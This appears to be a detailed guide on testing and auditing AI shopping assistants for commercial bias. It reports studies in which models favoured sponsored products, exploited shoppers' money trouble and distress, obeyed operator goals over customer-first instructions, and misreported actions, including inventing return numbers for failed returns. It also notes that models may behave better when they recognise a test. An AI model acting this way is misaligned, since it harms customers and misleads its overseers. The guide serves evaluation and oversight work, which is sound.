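log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β* × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + *γ* × commission

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The price difference is negative, and dividing it by wealth brings it closer to zero for richer users, to whom $700 matters less. A high *β* means that the model takes account of how much the price difference burdens the user, and a high *γ* means that it responds to the operator's income. The researchers rescaled both terms so that one unit is a typical variation.

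GPT-5.1 with reasoning had an *α* of 0.33, a *β* of 0.81 and a *γ* of 0.35. The *α* presumably means that the model recommended the sponsored flight 33% of the time in an average case, since the published *α* values all lie between 0 and 1 and nearly match values that another table labels as probabilities. Reducing the burden on the user by one unit multiplies the odds by *e*^0.81, or about 2.2, which raises the rate from 33% to 53%. Adding one unit of commission instead raises it from 33% to only 41%.

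Most models responded more to the user's wealth than to the commission, but a model with a low *γ* can still be unfair. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning had a *γ* of zero and an *α* of 0.93, meaning it recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time, whatever the commission. An evaluator who varied only the size of the commission would find no effect and might pass the model.

The researchers also added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, only in the website's, or in both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though many still fell well short of putting the customer first. But in all but one case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often with any of these instructions than with none. Even when told to serve only the customer, they often recommended them more than 90% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that such an instruction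 helps without testing it.

### Reruns and newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the tests on ten other open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and found much the same behaviour. The ten open-weight models made sponsored recommendations at rates from 17% (Phi-4-mini) to 81% (Qwen3.5-9B), and all ten favoured the sponsor more often with richer users.

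However, its claim to have closely reproduced the original *α* for GPT-3.5 is doubtful. It compares its own 0.81 with the original 0.86, but the 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a rate of 69%, while the 0.86 is apparently a rate of 86%.

Jiang, Li and colleagues tested more recent commercial models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026). They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They first asked each of 15 models 20 times without any commercial instruction. If a model clearly preferred one option, they made the other the operator's goal, so any rise in recommendations of that option must come from the instruction.

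Nine open-weight models pushed the operator's option in 14% of replies without the instruction and 54% with it. With the instruction, three Gemini models did so in 86 to 91% of replies. The rate for OpenAI's models fell across generations, from 67% for GPT-4.1 mini to 31% for GPT-5.4 mini and at most 2.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The instruction was firmer than the hint about airlines, so these rates are not comparable with the earlier ones. They do show that a current model can avoid steering customers this way, and that others still do it nearly every time.

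### Step 1: write the scenarios

An evaluator can start with the seven situations and add the products, prices and faults that the assistant will deal with. The requests should sound like real shoppers, partly because a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 2,528 real requests for buying advice from public chatbot logs, and the product questions in their final sample had a median length of eight words. A shop can also draw requests from its own search records.

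The price gaps need to vary, because a large gap reveals only a very strong bias. In the ranking formula *value − price + w × commission*, a $1,350 flight that pays a 20% commission outranks an equally good $600 flight that pays none only if *w* exceeds 750/270, or about 2.8. An operator that valued its own dollar as much as the customer's (*w* = 1) would pass the flight test. At the same commission rate, a test with headphones at $100 and $120 detects a *w* above 0.83, and a test with headphones at $100 and $102 detects a *w* above about 0.1. Testing gaps from 2% to 50% would show roughly how strong the bias is.

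Some test scenarios should make the sponsored product the better choice. A test that counted only sponsored recommendations would give a perfect score to an assistant that never recommended pair B, even to someone willing to pay for its noise blocking.

### Step 2: randomise which product is sponsored

For each scenario, the evaluator makes pair A the sponsored product in half the conversations and pair B in the other half. Everything else stays the same, including the prices.

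Suppose an assistant choosing between two pairs of headphones picks pair B 80% of the time, regardless of which pair is sponsored. If each pair is sponsored in half of the conversations, the assistant picks the sponsored pair 80% of the time when it is B and 20% of the time when it is A, which averages to 50%. Its preference for B doesn't affect this average, so any rate clearly above 50% is an effect of sponsorship. With five products, one of them sponsored in each conversation, the neutral rate is 20%, provided each product is sponsored equally often.

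The evaluator has to switch the sponsorship everywhere it appears, which may include the system prompt, the product feed, the commission records and the labels on screen. This also directly tests any promise by the operator that commission does not affect the ranking.

### Step 3: run matched versions with and without sponsorship

The flight experiment could not cancel out the effect of price in this way, because the sponsored flight was always more expensive. Every system prompt also named sponsors. A neutral model would presumably have chosen the cheaper flight nearly every time, but the experiment did not measure this.

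Testers should compare the assistant with a version that has no sponsors. Both versions should be tested on the same date with the same scenarios, model and settings, and differ only in the commercial instruction and data. The comparison also shows changes that can't be seen from the assistant's final choice alone, such as longer descriptions of the sponsored product or missing caveats.

Jiang and colleagues made the operator's goal the option that the model would otherwise reject. This makes the test very sensitive, because the rate at which the model chooses that option starts close to zero. But they kept only decisions on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. This excludes most near-ties, where a small preference for paying sellers can settle the choice, so the evaluator also needs the randomised test.

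### Step 4: vary the user and the wording

When testers vary the user's description, they should change only one sentence, such as replacing "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with "Money is not an issue for me right now". If they compared two whole biographies, there would be too many differences to tell which one caused a result.

The added effect of sponsorship on vulnerable users is its effect on them minus its effect on other users. Suppose sponsorship raises the share of replies that use the shopper's finances as a sales argument from 5% to 30% when the shopper is short of money, and from 5% to 15% otherwise. The extent to which the assistant exploits money trouble is then (30 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 15 percentage points.

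Measured this way, the open-weight models in that study scored 10.4 points for exploiting customers' money trouble and 6.7 for exploiting emotional distress. One told the customer to take the $150 voucher instead of the $420 refund "considering how tight things are right now". The newest Gemini model scored 21.6 points for money trouble and 19.4 for distress. GPT-5.4 mini used such arguments less on people who were short of money, and told one of them not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

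The evaluator should also test the exact system prompt that customers' conversations will use, along with a few rewordings. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between three phrasings of their hint, on average across models, but Jiang and colleagues found that larger changes matter. Presenting the goal as approved company policy raised the open-weight models' rate from 54% to 62%, and promising the model points for success raised it to 69%. Telling the model to hide the goal lowered the rate to 26%, but the model exploited money trouble as much as before.

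### Step 5: test the whole product

Both studies tested models through their developer interfaces (APIs), with the options already in the prompt. A real assistant also searches, remembers earlier chats and displays product cards, and each of these can introduce or remove bias. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's consumer interface and its API within a second of each other, the two answers shared on average only 12% of the websites they cited, compared with 15% for Gemini. The consumer interface and the API may have used different models, but a tester who used only the API would have missed that too.

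The evaluator should enter requests, by hand or by script, on the same screen shoppers use and save what appears there. Test accounts should start with no history so that the first conversation doesn't influence the rest, except in scenarios that test memory.

If the assistant places orders, its report has to match what it did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks, including shopping and returns, in simulated apps and exposed them to pressures such as a sponsor's request or a broken file. They compared each model's report with the record of its actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 25% of the runs that a judging model could decide, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%, GPT-6 Astra in 2% and Claude Opus 5 in none. These rates combine six kinds of pressure, so they do not show the effect of sponsorship alone. In one return task, GLM 5.3 FlashX rejected the sponsor's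 instruction and would have passed a test for favouritism alone, but it then invented return numbers for returns that had failed.

### Step 6: score the answers

If the assistant's answers have fixed fields, software can count how often it recommends each product. For free text, evaluators usually have another language model judge the answers, and that model's mistakes can change the result more than the sponsorship does.

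*Just Ask for a Table* reports three such mistakes, all later corrected. One judge had too little room to finish its reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as unclear. This put the sponsored rate at 4.7%, when that judge's real figure was 65%. Some models' answers arrived in an unexpected data field, and the software stored them as blank. Another judge could read the models' private reasoning and took the word "sponsoring" there to mean that the user had been told, which cut the measured rate of hidden sponsorship to 3%.

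Judges also disagree about what counts as disclosure. On the same 1,000 replies, one judge found hidden sponsorship in 5% and two others found it in about a third. The original study relied on a single judge, so its high figures for hidden sponsorship are less certain than its figures for which flight the models recommended.

A sensible minimum is to use judges from two different model families and have two people label a few hundred replies without knowing which version produced them. Jiang and colleagues did this with 300 replies. When the two people agreed, the judges' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time. The evaluator should also read some raw transcripts before trusting any total, especially one close to 0% or 100%.

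### Step 7: run enough conversations

If an assistant recommends the sponsored product in a share *p* of *n* conversations, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. For 50 recommendations in 100 conversations, this margin is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

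Comparing two versions takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 20% to 30%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

| Rise to detect | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | 80 |
| From 20% to 30% | 290 |
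| From 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| From 20% to 22% | 6,500 |

The randomised test needs fewer conversations because the neutral rate is known in advance. Distinguishing a 60% rate from a 50% rate takes about 200 conversations in total, compared with about 770 for two separate versions.

These formulas assume independent conversations. Asking one question 290 times shows only how the assistant answers that question. If each scenario runs *m* times and answers within a scenario have a correlation of *r*, *n* conversations give about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 29 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 290 conversations are equivalent to about 78 independent ones. Using the same scenarios in both versions recovers some of the lost precision, but writing more scenarios usually helps more than repeating them.

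Checking more groups of users makes false alarms more likely. At the 5% level, an evaluator who checks 20 independent groups has a 64% chance of at least one. The evaluator should fix the main measure in advance and retest any surprising result for one group on a fresh set of conversations.

### Step 8: set a pass mark, then test again

EU, UK and US law set no numerical pass mark, so the operator has to choose one, and should do so before seeing any results. "No significant difference" is a bad choice because a smaller test is more likely to pass. Suppose the assistant recommends pair B in 20 of 100 conversations without sponsorship and 25 of 100 with it. The difference is not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 17, so the test was too small to rule out a large increase.

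A better rule requires the whole interval to lie below a limit, such as a rise of 5 points. If the true effect is zero and the base rate is 20%, an assistant has an 80% chance of passing with about 1,000 conversations per version. An operator can translate the limit into money. If sponsorship leads 5% of shoppers to buy pair B instead of pair A, and each loses $20, the average loss is $1 per shopper. If that is too much, the operator needs a lower limit and a larger test.

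Some failures should not be allowed at any rate, such as giving false stock levels, concealing payments or recommending payday loans to people in distress. Even if a test of 300 conversations finds no such failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in a million conversations. The operator should also set separate limits for poorer, distressed and inexperienced users, so that good results for everyone else cannot hide harm to them.

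The operator has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, system prompt, search, product feed or commission terms. According to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a model update can drastically change which products shopping agents choose. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so a small weekly run is worthwhile even if the operator has changed nothing. Some scenarios should stay hidden from the team that writes the prompts. Otherwise, the team may fix the assistant's behavior only in the scenarios it has seen.

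### How a biased assistant can still pass

An assistant's questions can steer shoppers, and testers who check only its final answer will miss this. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, separated asking from recommending. One model wrote a question for a simulated shopper. Another, which was not told who the sponsor was, recommended a product based on the reply.

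In one of Li's examples, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life. One is more comfortable, and the other has a different advantage. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who mainly wants comfort answers "comfort". So does a shopper who mainly wants the other pair's advantage, because the question doesn't mention it and they care more about comfort than battery life. Both get the comfortable pair, which is the wrong one for the second shopper.

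Li ran 40 cases and swapped the sponsor within each pair of products. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Equal treatment should produce this rate, because in a fifth of the cases the shopper could afford neither product. When the question writer was told to ask about the sponsor's strong point and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. The change made 12 shoppers worse off and none better off.

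A judge read 20 of these conversations and found that every recommendation was consistent with what the shopper had said, but that the questions failed to cover the main trade-off in all 20. Evaluators should therefore score the questions as well as the answers, and give each simulated shopper fixed preferences in advance so they can tell whether the shopper got the right product.

The shoppers and products in Li's experiment were artificial, and the harmful instruction was explicit. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would benefit, changed no choices. The experiment shows that a test can miss this kind of steering, but it is not evidence that operators use it.

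Switching sponsorship among the products that reach the comparison also fails to reveal bias in the catalogue or the search, because that bias can exclude products earlier. To detect it, the evaluator has to add good unsponsored products to the catalogue and count how often they reach the comparison.

An average can also hide steering that affects mainly one group of users. In the flight test, Gemini 3 Pro sent users to a flight at twice the price 37% of the time overall, but about 65% of the time for richer users and 8% for poorer ones. An operator with a 40% limit on the overall rate would have passed the model even though it sent most richer users to the more expensive flight.

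Bias that a model has learned from past sales is the hardest to find, because the model may keep favouring an old sponsor's brand after the evaluator gives the sponsorship to someone else. The randomised test then returns a perfect 50%, and the versions with and without sponsors look the same. The evaluator can instead replace the brand names with invented ones and see whether the recommendations change, or compare the assistant's recommendations with the choices of independent product testers who know the shopper's needs and budget.

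## Detecting manipulation in live conversations and in outside audits

Shoppers will make requests that no evaluator thought to test, and an assistant's model, product feeds and commercial deals keep changing after release. The operator therefore has to keep checking live conversations, using the transcripts, the list of paying sellers and the sales records. Researchers, journalists and regulators usually see only what appears on the screen, so they need other methods.

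### Classifiers that read transcripts

A transcript classifier is a program that labels a conversation, for example as "manipulative" or "acceptable". Some are small neural networks trained on labelled examples, and others are general language models given written instructions.

Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, tested both kinds on 630 conversations written by a language model. The simulated users ranged from young children to elderly people. For 330 of the conversations, the prompts also named one of eleven sales tactics, such as rational persuasion, flattery or pressure.

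Each conversation had one of three labels: "solicited" if the user explicitly asked for a recommendation, "unsolicited" if the chatbot brought up a product without being asked, and "no sales" if the chatbot recommended nothing. Two people checked the labels and corrected or regenerated conversations that did not fit. Each label covered 210 conversations, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

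| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one example of each label | 86.4% |
| Small neural network | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with the small network's prediction as a hint | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.9% |
| GPT-4 with the same kind of hint | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with instructions only | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 65.4% |

Three examples improved GPT-4's accuracy by 21 percentage points, so an operator should not rely on written definitions alone. The hint brought Llama up to the small network's accuracy but no further, perhaps because Llama mostly copied the hint. The small network takes up about 400 megabytes and could run on a shopper's own phone, so a consumer organisation could offer monitoring without collecting anyone's chats.

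Deol and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small, artificial and entirely in English. The labels are a bigger problem for shopping assistants, because their users have nearly always asked for a recommendation. The bad answer about headphones, with its false stock level and one-sided warning, would count as "solicited". A classifier that applied these labels perfectly would detect a chatbot that starts selling during a chat about homework, but it would miss most manipulation by shopping assistants.

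### Detectors of hidden advertisements

Other researchers have built detectors for ads inside generated answers. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) describes a hypothetical search engine that uses a language model to insert ads into its replies. The paper's dataset contains 6,041 replies with an ad, as well as replies without one, and marks exactly which characters belong to each ad. The ads shared little vocabulary. Even within one broad topic, two sentences with ads scored only 7.6 for shared words, on a scale that presumably runs to 100. A list of suspicious words would therefore miss most of the ads.

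In the 2025 Touché research competition, teams worked on both hiding ads and finding them. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes one team's methods for each task. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes how another team trained its ad writer and its detector against each other. This gives the detector harder examples to learn from, but it also produces better-hidden ads. A detector trained on cheerful plugs may also overlook an ad that reads like sober advice. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) studies detection across such styles.

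High scores on these tasks would not directly predict performance in shopping, where even honest answers have to name brands. An ad detector doesn't test whether a passage is misleading. It should flag an honest, labelled ad for pair B, but it isn't designed to flag an answer that omits a warning about pair B's ear pads.

An operator can detect manipulation better by asking a classifier narrow questions, because it can give the classifier the product records. "Which known faults does this answer mention, and for which products?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this manipulative?" The operator can also ask whether the assistant kept pushing after the shopper refused. Ordinary software can check the assistant's claims about stock and prices against the records without a language model. Tests before release also provide training examples, since the evaluator knows which transcripts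 came from a version instructed to promote products.

The team that writes the assistant's prompts should not use the same classifier to choose which prompt to keep. If it tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the most sales and the fewest alarms, it may select a prompt that manipulates buyers in ways the classifier can't detect. Deol and colleagues warn of a similar misuse, in which companies train chatbots to avoid detection.

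### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a month, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are manipulative. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags:

- 9,000 manipulative conversations (90% of 10,000)
- 49,500 acceptable ones (5% of 990,000)

Of the 58,500 flagged conversations, 15% are manipulative. The classifier also misses 1,000 manipulative conversations. The share of flagged conversations that are manipulative depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common manipulation is.

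| Share of conversations that are manipulative | False-alarm rate | Conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 18,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50,850 | 2% |

The assistant in the last row is better, but almost every flag its reviewers see would be a false alarm. They may well start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

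Reading all 58,500 flagged conversations at three minutes each would take 2,925 hours, or about 73 working weeks. Reading a random sample of 1,000 takes 50 hours and is enough to estimate the share of flags that are real cases to within about 2 percentage points. The sample is usually also enough to find the cause, because a bad line in the system prompt affects thousands of conversations in the same way. Once reviewers recognise the pattern, the operator can fix the prompt and search the logs for other shoppers it affected. Reviewers should still read every flagged conversation that involves debt, distress or a shopper who may be a child, because a single case can do serious harm.

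The operator could replace each flagged answer with a plain comparison table that software fills in, so that a false alarm does the shopper little harm. It should not simply block every flagged answer, because this would stop 49,500 good answers along with 9,000 bad ones.

A team cannot tell how many manipulative conversations the classifier misses by reading only the ones it flags. In the example, only about one in 940 unflagged conversations is manipulative, so the team would have to read roughly 9,400 to find ten. It could do less work by mixing known manipulative transcripts into the stream and counting how many the classifier catches, though these may be easier to spot than kinds of manipulation nobody has thought of.

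If the operator knows both error rates, it can estimate how common manipulation is without reading anything:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 1%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.85% instead of 5%, an assistant that never manipulated anyone would produce the same 58,500 flags. The formula is better suited to spotting changes. If the share flagged jumps from 5.85% to 7% on the day of a prompt update, the operator should investigate before trying to pin down the exact rate.

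### Comparing sponsored and other products

Operators can also look for manipulation by using their list of paying sellers to mark the sponsored products in thousands of answers, then comparing how the assistant describes those products with how it describes the rest. The most useful measures are the length of each description, the share with a caveat and the share with strong praise. In the e-book experiment, the differences between the two groups were large when the models were told to persuade and almost disappeared when they weren't.

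Software can count words, and a language model can mark caveats and praise. The model will make errors, but errors that affect both groups equally can't create a difference between them, so the model should not see which products are sponsored. If about half the descriptions contain caveats, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 descriptions in each group and about 1.4 points with 10,000.

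A gap can also have an innocent explanation, because sellers of good products may be more willing to pay for promotion. The operator can account for this by tracking the same product as its commercial terms change. Suppose the assistant mentions the ear pads in 60% of its answers about pair B before the seller starts paying commission, and in 40% afterwards. Over the same period, its mentions of faults in similar headphones without a new deal fall from 60% to 57%. The change associated with the commission is (40 − 60) − (57 − 60), or −17 percentage points. This is strong grounds for an investigation, unless the seller also improved the ear pads that month.

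An operator whose assistant receives commercial information can check whether it affects recommendations by withholding it from a small random share of live conversations and comparing them with the rest. If the operator has promised that commission has no effect, any clear difference means the promise is false. A retailer also needs to run this comparison for profit margins, because it can gain from steering buyers to a higher-margin product even when no seller pays it a commission.

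This method misses anything the assistant does equally to all products. If the assistant gave false stock notices for every pair of headphones, the method would find no difference between them, though a check against the stock records would catch the false notices immediately. The method also can't show that the catalogue excluded a better pair before the assistant wrote anything. Equal word counts prove little on their own, because thirty words about a carrying case don't tell the buyer about a fault.

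### Returns, regret and complaints

Returns can reveal purchases that shoppers regret. Raw return rates are hard to interpret because shoes come back more often than batteries. Comparing buyers of the same product is more informative. Suppose 8% of people who found a pair of headphones through ordinary search return it, compared with 12% of those who bought the same pair on the assistant's advice. With 1,000 buyers in each group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the groups may differ in other ways, since people who ask for advice may know less about headphones.

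Someone who paid $20 too much for good headphones has no obvious reason to send them back. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. In the investment experiment, people whose chatbot had promoted the worse provider rated its advice only slightly lower than others did. A regret survey should therefore show buyers what they did not know, such as the commission on pair B and the price of pair A, then ask whether they would make the same choice again. It should also ask why, because some people may be annoyed at the assistant but still like the product.

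Complaints are worth reading one by one because they can include details a reviewer can check, such as "it told me there were only two left." The number of complaints is much less informative. Most people don't notice when an assistant steers them, so they won't complain, and a month without complaints is weak evidence that the assistant is fair.

Software can also look for signs of manipulation that shoppers miss by checking, after each sale, whether the assistant had found a cheaper product that met all the shopper's stated requirements. If buyers of sponsored products often passed over such an alternative and buyers of other products rarely did, the operator can estimate how many dollars the manipulation cost shoppers. Some of those buyers will have had good reasons for paying more that they never told the assistant.

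This monitoring involves reading private conversations, which can mention illness, money trouble or a divorce. The operator can remove names and addresses before review and delete most transcripts once it has the counts. It should keep longer records of the system prompt version, the commercial terms and the list of candidate products, because nobody can investigate an old recommendation without them.

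### How outside audits work

Outside auditors can ask real users to share their conversations, or they can talk to the assistant themselves through test accounts, known as sock puppets. Real users provide realistic chats, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that audits relying on them are hard to scale and don't let auditors change one fact about a person and observe the effect. Auditors can do this with sock puppets, for example by giving two accounts the same history except for a remark about money, although sock puppets only imitate shoppers.

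In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran the most detailed outside audit of shopping advice so far. They drew on their 2,528 real requests for buying advice, which a language model had picked out and people had checked. From these they chose 117 general questions about physical products, keeping the original spelling.

They sent each question three times to five services: ChatGPT's website, Google's Gemini website, OpenAI's API, Google's API, and Google Search, where they looked for an AI Overview. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 answers. Nearly all the missing answers were from Google searches where the software could not recover an AI Overview.

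Each visit to a chatbot's website came from a Dutch internet address and used a fresh, logged-out browser, so earlier chats could not affect the answer.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Products shared by two answers to the same question | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Websites shared by two answers to the same question | 26% | 30% | 46% |

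The first two rows cover only answers that named a product or brand. A language model labelled the answers, and its agreement with people on first-person preferences was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Errors of that size can't explain a gap between 79% and 7%.

"My pick would be pair B" suggests that somebody has weighed the options, though it is not manipulation in itself. ChatGPT's picks changed so much between repeats that a shopper should not rely much on any one of them. For 27 to 40% of the questions, a service also called some product "best" in some repeats but not in others.

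ChatGPT and Gemini cited very different websites for the same question. They shared an average of only 5.4% of their cited websites, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. The most frequently cited sites were TechRadar and Tom's Guide for ChatGPT, PCMag for Gemini, and Reddit and YouTube for AI Overviews.

### Why auditors should use the consumer product

Audits through an API are cheaper and easier to control, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the API's answers mostly cited different websites from the consumer product's answers. They measured overlap by dividing the number of websites that two answers share by the total number of different websites the two answers cite. If each answer cites three sites and they share one, the overlap is one in five, or 20%. The average overlap between the API and the consumer website was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

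These figures look less extreme when compared with repeat visits to the same website. Two visits to ChatGPT's website with the same question shared only 26.0% of their sources, and two visits to Gemini's shared 29.8%. Switching to the API cut the overlap to about half of that. ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers more often and technology magazines less often than its website did, so an auditor who used only the API might have overestimated how much ChatGPT relies on sellers' own pages when answering shoppers.

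The audit can't explain the difference. The researchers chose API models that seemed to match the websites, but ChatGPT's website did not show which model it was using. They also compared only the sources, so the API and the consumer product may agree more closely on which headphones to recommend. They did not test Claude or any retailer's assistant, and a logged-in shopper with a long chat history might get different advice.

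### How often to repeat a question

One answer shows an auditor only part of what an assistant recommends. Žatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, sent 50 buying questions to six models 15 times each. For a typical question, one answer contained 62 to 77% of the brands expected in five answers, depending on the model. Ten answers contained 93 to 95% of the brands found across all 15.

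The calculation works as follows. If a brand appears in *f* of 15 answers, the chance of seeing it in at least one of *k* answers picked at random is

1 − C(15 − *f*, *k*) ÷ C(15, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A brand that appears in three of the 15 answers has a 20% chance of turning up in one answer, 52% in three and 98% in ten.

The results depend partly on how the software recognises brand names. One filter discarded single-word names that appeared only once, including a real company, GoHighLevel. When Žatuchin had a language model reassess all the candidate names, including the discarded ones, the range for ten answers became 89.5 to 94.7%. The experiment used only APIs and counted any mention of a brand, even an unfavourable one. Žatuchin is affiliated with a company in the field, Rankfor.AI.

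Ten repeats are enough to list most of the brands but far too few to measure bias. If an assistant recommends pair B in three of ten answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An auditor who suspects favouritism needs many questions as well as many repeats.

### Measuring ads in ChatGPT

Auditors also have to record the advertisements around an answer. Asking the chatbot about them does not work. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, ChatGPT gave wrong information about its own ads. An auditor should save a screenshot and the underlying page data, then note each ad's advertiser, label, position and final link destination. The destination matters because redirecting services that pass on user identifiers are often missing from lists of known trackers, according to research that Pouryousef and colleagues cite.

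Emma Lurie and colleagues published the first detailed study of these ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 sock puppet accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic make-up. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per 100 conversations. The rate was much higher for requests for product recommendations.

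Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of seeing an ad by about 2%, so a $50,000 difference lowers them by nearly two-thirds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). This figure is approximate because the published ratio is rounded. Lurie and colleagues found no significant link with race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out. They can't say why income mattered, and the pattern does not prove that OpenAI targets poorer people. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers.

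Marketing firms have published much higher rates.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Sessions with requests for product recommendations | 10–14% |
| Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* | More than 400,000 answers in 12 categories | About 13% |
| SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* | About 50,000 commercial prompts in the US | 26% |
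| cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* | US prompts, with a bias towards commercial ones | 51% |

These figures have different denominators, so the differences between them do not show that anyone miscounted. An auditor will see more ads when asking more commercial questions, and cloro warns that its rate is not a share of all ChatGPT use. Within Evertune's categories, the rate ranged from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. The firms also collected their data at different times while OpenAI was expanding its advertising. An auditor with a Plus account would have recorded no ads.

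OpenAI promised to keep ads away from sensitive topics, but SE Ranking found ads on 28.7% of its healthcare prompts. It also found ads beside prompts about news and politics, and more than half of those ads were unrelated to the prompt. These ads may not break the promise, because "healthcare" may include ordinary shopping questions, such as which thermometer to buy, and OpenAI may define sensitive topics more narrowly than SE Ranking does. A regulator could find out whether they do by reading the prompts.

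SE Ranking also reports that 96.4% of the time, the answer above an ad did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is weak evidence that ads don't influence answers, because an assistant can recommend a product without citing its seller. There is also no baseline for comparison. If ChatGPT cited the same companies in only 1% of answers before they advertised, a rate of 3.6% would be suspicious.

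Outsiders can also learn about the system by buying ads. The news site 404 Media did so in October 2026 and found that advertisers can target particular ChatGPT users by uploading lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID*, 2026). An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to aim ads at the people on a list, but can use a smaller list to exclude people. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see which individuals matched.

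The exclusion rule might allow a randomised experiment. A researcher could advertise a product, exclude a random half of their own test accounts from seeing the ad, and compare how often ChatGPT recommends the product to each half. A difference would suggest that seeing the ad affects the answers. But if OpenAI favoured advertisers for every user, both halves would get the same biased advice and the comparison would show no difference.

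### What outsiders cannot see

An outside audit can show that an assistant recommends pair B in 60% of answers and describes it more warmly than pair A, but only the operator has the records that would show whether anyone paid for this.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Whether the operator told the model to favour particular sellers |
| List of paying sellers and their terms | Whether warmer descriptions go to the products that earn the most |
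| Logs of search results and candidate products | Whether pair A dropped out before the comparison, and why |
| Logs of real conversations | How many shoppers got misleading advice, and which groups got more of it |
| Training data and rewards | Whether the model learned to favour a product without an instruction |

Ads identify some paying sellers but do not reveal commissions. A system prompt that a user gets a chatbot to reveal is also poor evidence, because the model may invent or shorten it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that, without access to training data or fine-tuning, users can't check whether a company has subtly adjusted the chatbot's answers to favour a product. Ad labels don't disclose such adjustments, since they describe only the ads.

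Outsiders have a much better chance of proving specific falsehoods. If twenty test accounts see "only two left" on twenty different days, outsiders hardly need the shop's stock records to show that the claim is false. A consumer organisation can buy pair B, measure how much train noise it blocks and compare the result with what the assistant claims. Such findings can give a regulator grounds to demand the internal records, and EU data-access rules may eventually let researchers see some of them.

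An operator that wants outsiders to believe its promises could let an independent auditor run the comparison of sponsored and other products on the full logs and publish only the totals. The auditor would have to choose the conversations itself and check the list of paying sellers against the operator's accounts. Otherwise, the operator could leave out the deals that matter most.
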